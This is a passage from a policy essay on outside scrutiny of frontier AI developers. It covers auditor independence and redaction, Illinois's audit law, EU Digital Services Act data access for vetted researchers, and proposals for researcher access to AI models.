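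The proposals have more in common on payment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they call for alternatives to having the audited company pay. Kalkar and colleagues explore a fund that would separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate. Redwood Research suggests that reviewers might promise not to take money from any AI company for five years.

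Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but readers have less reason to trust a favourable result from it than from METR.

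However, changing who pays would not remove the pressure METR described, because evaluators would still need the developer to let them in. METR took no fee from OpenAI and still worried about whether companies would invite it back.

### Who should redact, and what should the public see?

The proposals mostly agree that developers need some right to redact. Charnock and colleagues would limit it to sensitive information and give the evaluator the final say over the rest, so that a company could not remove a finding merely because it was embarrassing. Redwood Research would have each company publish its redaction policy in advance. Reviewers would then say whether the company had followed the policy. Because a company could follow a bad policy, they would also say separately whether the redacted text contained key evidence of risk.

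They differ more on what the public should receive. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet carried out. The developer would publish its own response with a plan, which would help when companies don't visibly act on outside findings. Brundage and colleagues would accept a summary or a redacted report for the public, with the full version going to company boards and sometimes regulators.

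Under their proposal, each report would also state how much the auditor had taken on trust, using four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, it can rule out serious deception by the company. They put the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level and say that nobody can yet carry out the top two. Audit reports would lapse when the facts behind them changed, for instance when a company replaced the model.

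Redwood Research's proposal would give outsiders the most information, because they would get the reviewers' comments as well as a public risk report containing nearly all the significant evidence. In the other proposals, the public mainly gets the reviewer's account of evidence it cannot see.

People proposing more openness acknowledge that employees who know an outsider is reading their messages may stop writing down their worries or discuss them elsewhere. Companies also have legal reasons for caution, since a court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on procedures for such demands. They also mention letting a developer withdraw before findings are published, which might make companies more willing to take part but would bring back the silent exit.

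### Illinois will require audits

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires the largest developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Although the developer still hires the auditor, the law requires an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues.

The same section of the law requires the developer to publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and test its protections. Outsiders will therefore be able to compare the framework with what the company does, as the Midas Project did in California. The two provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote do not mention publishing the audit. If the public sees only the framework, the audit will mostly help the company and anyone else who receives the results.

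A compliance audit is also narrower than METR's reviews were. Suppose a company promised in its framework to survey its staff before releasing a model. An auditor could confirm that the survey took place without asking whether 16 people and a lowest answer of "below 50%" were good enough. The scope of these audits will depend largely on whether auditors read the law's requirements as covering the quality of the company's risk assessments.

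The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. That would take some of the choice of reviewer away from developers, but the department also houses the government testing centre that has stopped publishing its results.

### What people outside the contract gain

Journalists and campaign groups probably gain the most from these reviews. They can quote METR's finding that Anthropic miscounted its survey, compare it with what the company wrote, and ask whether the company corrected the error. Senator Hawley used the Hugging Face review similarly when he wrote to OpenAI. Safety researchers can also learn from criticism of methods. Any developer planning a staff survey now knows to include an answer option below 1%, ask more people and avoid leading questions.

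Academics who want to recompute a result gain much less. They have no survey responses to reanalyse, and they can't test the versions of the models that METR used. They must also accept some of METR's reasoning on trust. For example, METR cited unpublished information from Anthropic as meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. This information included an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, and nobody outside the agreement can judge how strong that evidence was.

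The made-up figures used earlier for drug and pesticide reviews give a rough idea of what a single admitted reviewer is worth. With half the flaws hidden from the public, the agency and 20 independent readers missed 14% of the visible flaws and 40% of the hidden ones, or about 27% overall. Now add one reviewer who sees everything and catches 30%, independently of the others:

- Flaws in the public half: 14% × 0.70 ≈ 10% missed
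- Flaws in the confidential half: 40% × 0.70 = 28% missed
- All flaws: about 19% missed

Publishing everything, without the extra reviewer, would reduce the share of flaws missed from 27% to about 14%. One good reviewer with full access to the confidential evidence therefore achieves nearly two-thirds of that reduction, at least when the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to everyone else's. With access to only a quarter of the evidence, the reviewer would reduce the share missed only to about 25%.

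The reviews so far have been closer to the second case. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February report but not the two on chemical and biological weapons, because it lacked the expertise. SecureBio, which found the weakness in how OpenAI had tested o3 on virology, has that expertise and also works with Anthropic. But SecureBio is on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, so if it found a similar weakness in Anthropic's testing, it would need the company's permission to publish it.

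## Could the law give vetted researchers a right to see the evidence?

METR and SecureBio see unpublished evidence because a developer has agreed to show it to them. A legal right of access would take that choice away from the developer. Article 40 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) created such a right for researchers who study large online platforms. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok, X and Google Search.

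Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. They can apply to the platform for data that anyone can see on its site, such as public posts. For internal data, such as records of what each user saw, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can then order the platform to provide the data. This second route, which opened in October 2025, is the better model for AI because the evidence in dispute is also internal.

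### How a researcher gets internal data

Article 40, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets seven conditions for approval, which covers only one project. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must show that the data are necessary for the project and proportionate to it, and that the project concerns "systemic risks" (broad dangers to society, such as harm to elections or public security) or the measures against them. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.

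The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) specifies that an employment contract can prove affiliation and a signed declaration can prove independence. Independence here concerns only commercial interests relevant to the project.

The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers may apply through the regulator in their own country, but its opinion doesn't bind the deciding regulator. The deciding regulator has 80 working days to decide, which it can extend if it gives reasons, and may consult independent experts. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" setting out the data, the deadline and the security conditions, and publishes an overview.

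The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The Commission wrote that commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, for example by tightening security, but not an automatic reason to refuse.

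The regulator rules on the objection within 15 days. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline and is not bound by the outcome. Either side can also go to court.

The regulator also decides how to secure the data. It can have the platform send the data to the researchers, or keep them in a secure environment where researchers can analyse them but not take a copy. The operator of that environment must give each researcher a separate login, log what each one does, and supply enough computing power for the project. The platform must provide codebooks and changelogs, and it cannot ban standard analysis tools unless the request allows it.

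Article 40 limits the researchers' promise to publish only by requiring them to respect the rights of the platform's users, mainly their privacy. The platform cannot veto publication, but the regulator may consider a proposed nondisclosure agreement when it sets the conditions for access. A badly drafted agreement could therefore give the platform back some control.

Researchers also need to know what to ask for, so the Commission's rules require each platform to publish a catalogue of its internal data and keep it up to date. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers can request data that are not in it. At a conference in Paris in November 2026, Commission official Victor Alamercery acknowledged the difficulty that the platforms themselves supply the data about the risks of their services. Researchers can cross-check the data against advertising registers, transparency reports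 and court documents, according to Alliancy's French news report *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

### What happened to the first requests

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how the regulator refused their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities, applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the refusal on February 19.

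The three applicants had failed five of the seven conditions. All three worked full time at universities but couldn't prove it to the regulator because their documents were not in one of its official languages. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* specifies English or Irish. The regulator also wanted more information about their commercial independence, their security, their reasons for needing the data and what they planned to publish.

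Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blamed themselves. They had written something like a grant application when the regulator needed a legal file that could survive a court challenge, and they had applied before it issued guidance. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, so the team was probably better prepared than most applicants. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A small institute may not have all of these.

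By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's note from the first half of 2026, reported that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any requests to platforms. The procedure was only months old, so this is weak evidence of how it will work in the long run.

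Researchers have had much more trouble with the other route, which covers public data and has applied since 2023. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, stress that this part of the decision concerned only public data. X had offered researchers roughly what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

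X accepted 4.7% of data access requests, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. Some of the rejected applications may have been poor, but X had also rejected people who couldn't prove that they would use the data only for research on systemic risks. The Commission found this interpretation of the rules too narrow. It also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay, as the German news site netzpolitik.org explained in *Digital Services Act*.

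Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, did not wait for the Commission and sued X in Berlin for access to study the run-up to Hungary's election. On February 17, 2026, the court ordered X to provide access until the end of June. The court also confirmed that researchers can sue where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case over a German election because it sued too late.

On July 15, the Commission accepted X's plan to make access free and speed up its vetting. Samuel (2026) pointed out in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that the published details were sparse, and that no applicant in a researcher-run tracker had received direct access from X.

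X's record is a good reason not to let AI developers choose their own vetted researchers. It also shows how slowly a right can take effect when a company resists. The duty applied from 2023, the Commission published its preliminary findings in July 2024, and X's plan came two years after that. An AI developer could replace its models several times in that time.

### What the AI Act has instead

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that the Act sets no minimum conditions for outside scrutiny.

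The EU AI Act does provide for a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office. Under Article 68, the Commission selects members for their expertise and their independence from AI developers. Article 90 lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The panel must explain its reasons. The Office may then use its powers but does not have to.

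The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer under Article 91. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this, from the panel or elsewhere, and demand access to the model and its source code.

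These powers go further than Article 40 in one respect, because a vetted researcher under the DSA cannot demand source code. A panel member who noticed that a developer had misread a biology trial could warn the Office, which could appoint experts to test the model again. But panel members must keep what they see confidential, and Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert. The Commission chooses the members, and the Office decides whether to act on what they find. If the Office ignored a good warning, outsiders might never learn of it.

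The voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to a right for outsiders. Companies that sign it promise to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. They must publish the criteria they use to choose among applicants. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. This would help someone who wants to test a model, but it doesn't let them see the tests the company has already run, and the company still chooses the evaluators.

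The DSA now covers one AI product. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Irish regulator will handle requests. Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a record of a conference talk, that ChatGPT got this label because the DSA has no category for large AI platforms and ChatGPT can search the web.

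A researcher could therefore soon ask the Irish regulator for internal OpenAI data. The Commission's examples of data that researchers can request include the results of pre-release tests on new features. But OpenAI could answer that a biology trial concerns the underlying model and not the search service. Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by taking the word to mean aggregated, ready-made datasets. The designation also doesn't cover other developers' models, or models that OpenAI uses only internally.

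Lawmakers may get a chance to fix some of this. The Commission is evaluating the DSA, including which services it covers, and is taking evidence until January 22, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

### Proposals for access to AI models

Harrington and Vermeulen studied six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The developers decided which researchers to help, and could favour research that suited them or didn't threaten their business. Some subsidised access, but researchers often couldn't get a model's filters or the versions from before its safety training. Most developers also didn't say clearly enough when they had changed a model, which made results hard to reproduce.

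They first recommend that developers provide subsidised access, clear version numbers, and several levels of access to models and data. They also want governments to set up or enable a scheme in which an independent body, instead of the developer, decides which researchers get access. Of the proposals, this is the closest to Article 40.

Legal protection for good-faith safety testing would solve another problem. Developers can suspend accounts for tests like those of Bowen and colleagues, who sent models dozens of requests that a filter had classed as unsafe. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few developers offered a proper appeal, and existing promises not to sue might also be too weak to reassure researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen propose broader promises, known as safe harbours, and a fast-track appeal for researchers. Nobody needs to approve researchers before a safe harbour protects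 them, so it also covers people without university posts, but it doesn't give anyone access to risk reports.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) covers evaluators who need to look inside a model. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send requests and read answers, while "white-box" access lets them examine everything, including the weights. In an intermediate arrangement, the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but can't copy it. Tlaie and Farrell preferred visits to the developer's premises but judged them unfeasible at the time, so they concentrated on remote access protected by secure enclaves (sealed-off parts of a computer that even its operator can't easily read), nondisclosure agreements and strict procedures. National authorities would accredit the evaluators. METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 have since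 shown that on-site reviews can work, at least for a few people at a time.

The most detailed treatment of security comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and talks with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project. They list seven ways that access can go wrong:

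- Someone steals the model.
- Someone learns enough to rebuild its abilities.
- Someone tampers with it.
- Someone gets past its safeguards.
- Someone exposes information by accident.
- Someone steals an evaluator's login.
- An evaluator's access continues after the work is over.

Hurel and colleagues then use a matrix to rate each danger for six types of access, from sending ordinary queries to seeing the model's internals, training data or evaluation data. They match the dangers with precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and setting an end date, and assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both.

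The framework could make it harder for a developer to refuse access on vague security grounds. If an evaluator wants only test results, the developer would have to explain which of the seven dangers applies and why the matching precaution isn't enough. But the framework covers only outside companies and independent researchers who study closed models, not government regulators, and the developer would presumably still choose whom to admit.

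| Proposal | Who would decide on access | Does it cover documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised and tiered access | The developer | Mostly models, with some data |
| Independently run access scheme | A body independent of the developer | Mostly models, with some data |
| Legal protection for good-faith testing | Nobody; the tester only has to follow the rules | No |
| Secure remote or on-site evaluation | The developer, among evaluators accredited by the state | Partly, such as information on training data |
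| RUSI framework | Presumably the developer | Evaluation data, but not filings to agencies |
| Article 40 extended to AI | A regulator | Yes, if the law defined "data" to include them |

Most of these proposals would mainly help researchers run new tests. An outsider who wants to check a developer's existing evidence would need something like the proposal in the last row.

### One request, from the catalogue to the published result

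Suppose the EU has extended the Article 40 procedure to AI, and a developer runs a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, with about 150 beginners doing laboratory tasks. The developer sends the results only to the AI Office, in a report concluding that AI made no significant difference. A statistician at a Dutch university wants to reanalyse the data.

| Step | Where the request could stall |
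|---|---|
| Finding out about the trial | Immediately, if developers don't have to publish a catalogue of their tests |
| Proving that she qualifies | Unlikely, if her papers are in order |
| Getting approval | Possibly, if the AI Office decides, because it has already accepted the developer's conclusion |
| Justifying the data | Unlikely for participants' results; quite likely for their conversations with the model |
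| The developer's objection | The same |
| Working securely | The conversations would need a much more secure room than the results |
| Publishing | Only over material that could identify participants or help an attacker |

The statistician's first step, learning that the trial took place, may be the hardest, because the Code doesn't always require even a public summary of a risk report. A catalogue like the DSA's would solve this, and listing a trial's title, date and number of participants would reveal very little.

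In the third step, lawmakers would have to decide whether the regulator that holds the evidence should also approve requests to see it. The DSA didn't face this choice, because platform regulators don't usually hold the data that researchers request, and their reputations have seldom depended on it. The AI Office would hold the evidence and have an opinion about it. It is the obvious body to approve requests because it knows which trials exist, but it might not welcome a researcher who wants to show that it missed something. Lawmakers could instead give the decision to a separate body, such as the national regulators that already handle Article 40 requests, and let the Office comment on requests.

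The statistician would have a better chance if she split her request in two. To recalculate the main result, she needs one row per participant, showing their group, the number of sessions they attended and the outcome of each task. These data would not help anyone make a virus. The developer would also struggle to claim them as a trade secret, since Hong and colleagues published the totals for a similar trial. Because the trial had only about 150 participants, she might be able to identify some of them, so she would have to follow data protection law.

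The conversations would be harder to share. She would need them to find out whether the models had refused to help or people had asked bad questions, but some could contain dangerous instructions. Neither of the DSA's grounds for objecting quite fits those, because working instructions for making a virus are not a weakness in the developer's service and not necessarily a trade secret. An AI version of Article 40 would need a third ground, for information that could cause serious harm outside the company. The developer would have the same duty to suggest an alternative, which in this case could be a count of refusals for each participant.

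If the developer used every stage of the procedure, the statistician would wait a long time:

- Decision on the application: 80 working days, or 16 weeks
- Objection and ruling: 30 days, or about 4 weeks
- Request for mediation and choice of mediator: 25 working days, or 5 weeks
- Mediation: 40 working days, or 8 weeks

That makes about 33 weeks, not counting holidays, extensions or a court case. The model in the trial might no longer be on sale by then. A law on AI could set shorter deadlines for simple requests, such as a request for a table of results without text.

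### Could vetting keep out the wrong people?

A vetted researcher could leak dangerous material, even from memory after reading it in a secure room. Logs might show who opened a file, but that is more useful for investigating a leak than preventing one. The best protection is to keep most researchers away from the material. Under the split request above, the statistician would see conversations only if her question required it, so a law could approve many more people to see results than to see transcripts.

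Foreign access raises a similar worry, because a hostile government could place someone at a university or put pressure on a researcher who has family in its country. The delegated regulation mentions possible risks to the EU's security as a reason for taking longer over a request, but Article 40 contains no test of loyalty or nationality. Background checks would be reasonable for access to conversations about viruses, but for a table of results they would mostly keep out useful critics.

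The United States might also object, since most of the leading developers are American. Republicans in the House of Representatives presented the Commission's decision against X as censorship. They would probably object just as much if a European official ordered an American company to show a biology trial to a Dutch professor.

Whoever approves researchers can also use that power to keep out critics. The DSA guards against this better than a developer's own programme. The regulator has to give reasons for a refusal, and in Ireland an applicant can ask for a review within 14 days, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). The regulator must also let a researcher respond before ending their access.

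The rules on who can apply are a bigger obstacle for campaigners. Harrington and Vermeulen noted that the definition of a research organisation may leave out groups that also do advocacy, and the Midas Project and most newspapers would probably fall into that category. They could work with a university, but only if it were willing to take on the legal responsibility. The DSA's public-data route admits non-profit groups without a university affiliation. An AI law could use this wider rule for results and keep the narrow one for dangerous material.

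Even without a veto, secrecy can make the published findings hard to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi worried that their contract would stop them from showing the data to anyone outside the team, including peer reviewers. If the statistician made a mistake in her reanalysis, readers would be no better able to spot it than a mistake in the developer's original analysis. She could publish her code and the totals for each group, which would be enough to repeat the main test. A second vetted team could check the rest by running the same code in the same environment. This would take less work than the first request if the regulator could approve it without starting again.

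There may also be too few suitable reviewers. Reviewing a biological-risk trial requires an understanding of laboratory work, statistics and AI models, and many people with that knowledge have worked for a developer. The DSA's rule helps because it covers only commercial interests relevant to the project, so someone who once advised Google on advertising could still examine Anthropic's trial. Regulators are short of people too. If one official spent ten working days on each of the 49 applications received by May, the work would take more than two years, and AI cases would probably take longer.

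A few approved researchers can't replace a public that can read the evidence, since they may miss something that others would notice. But unlike a confidential filing, the procedure requires researchers to make their results free to read, and requires the regulator to publish an overview of each request it approves, including the topic, the company and a description of the data. A journalist who read the overview of the statistician's request would learn that the trial existed, and could ask the developer about its findings months before the statistician had finished.
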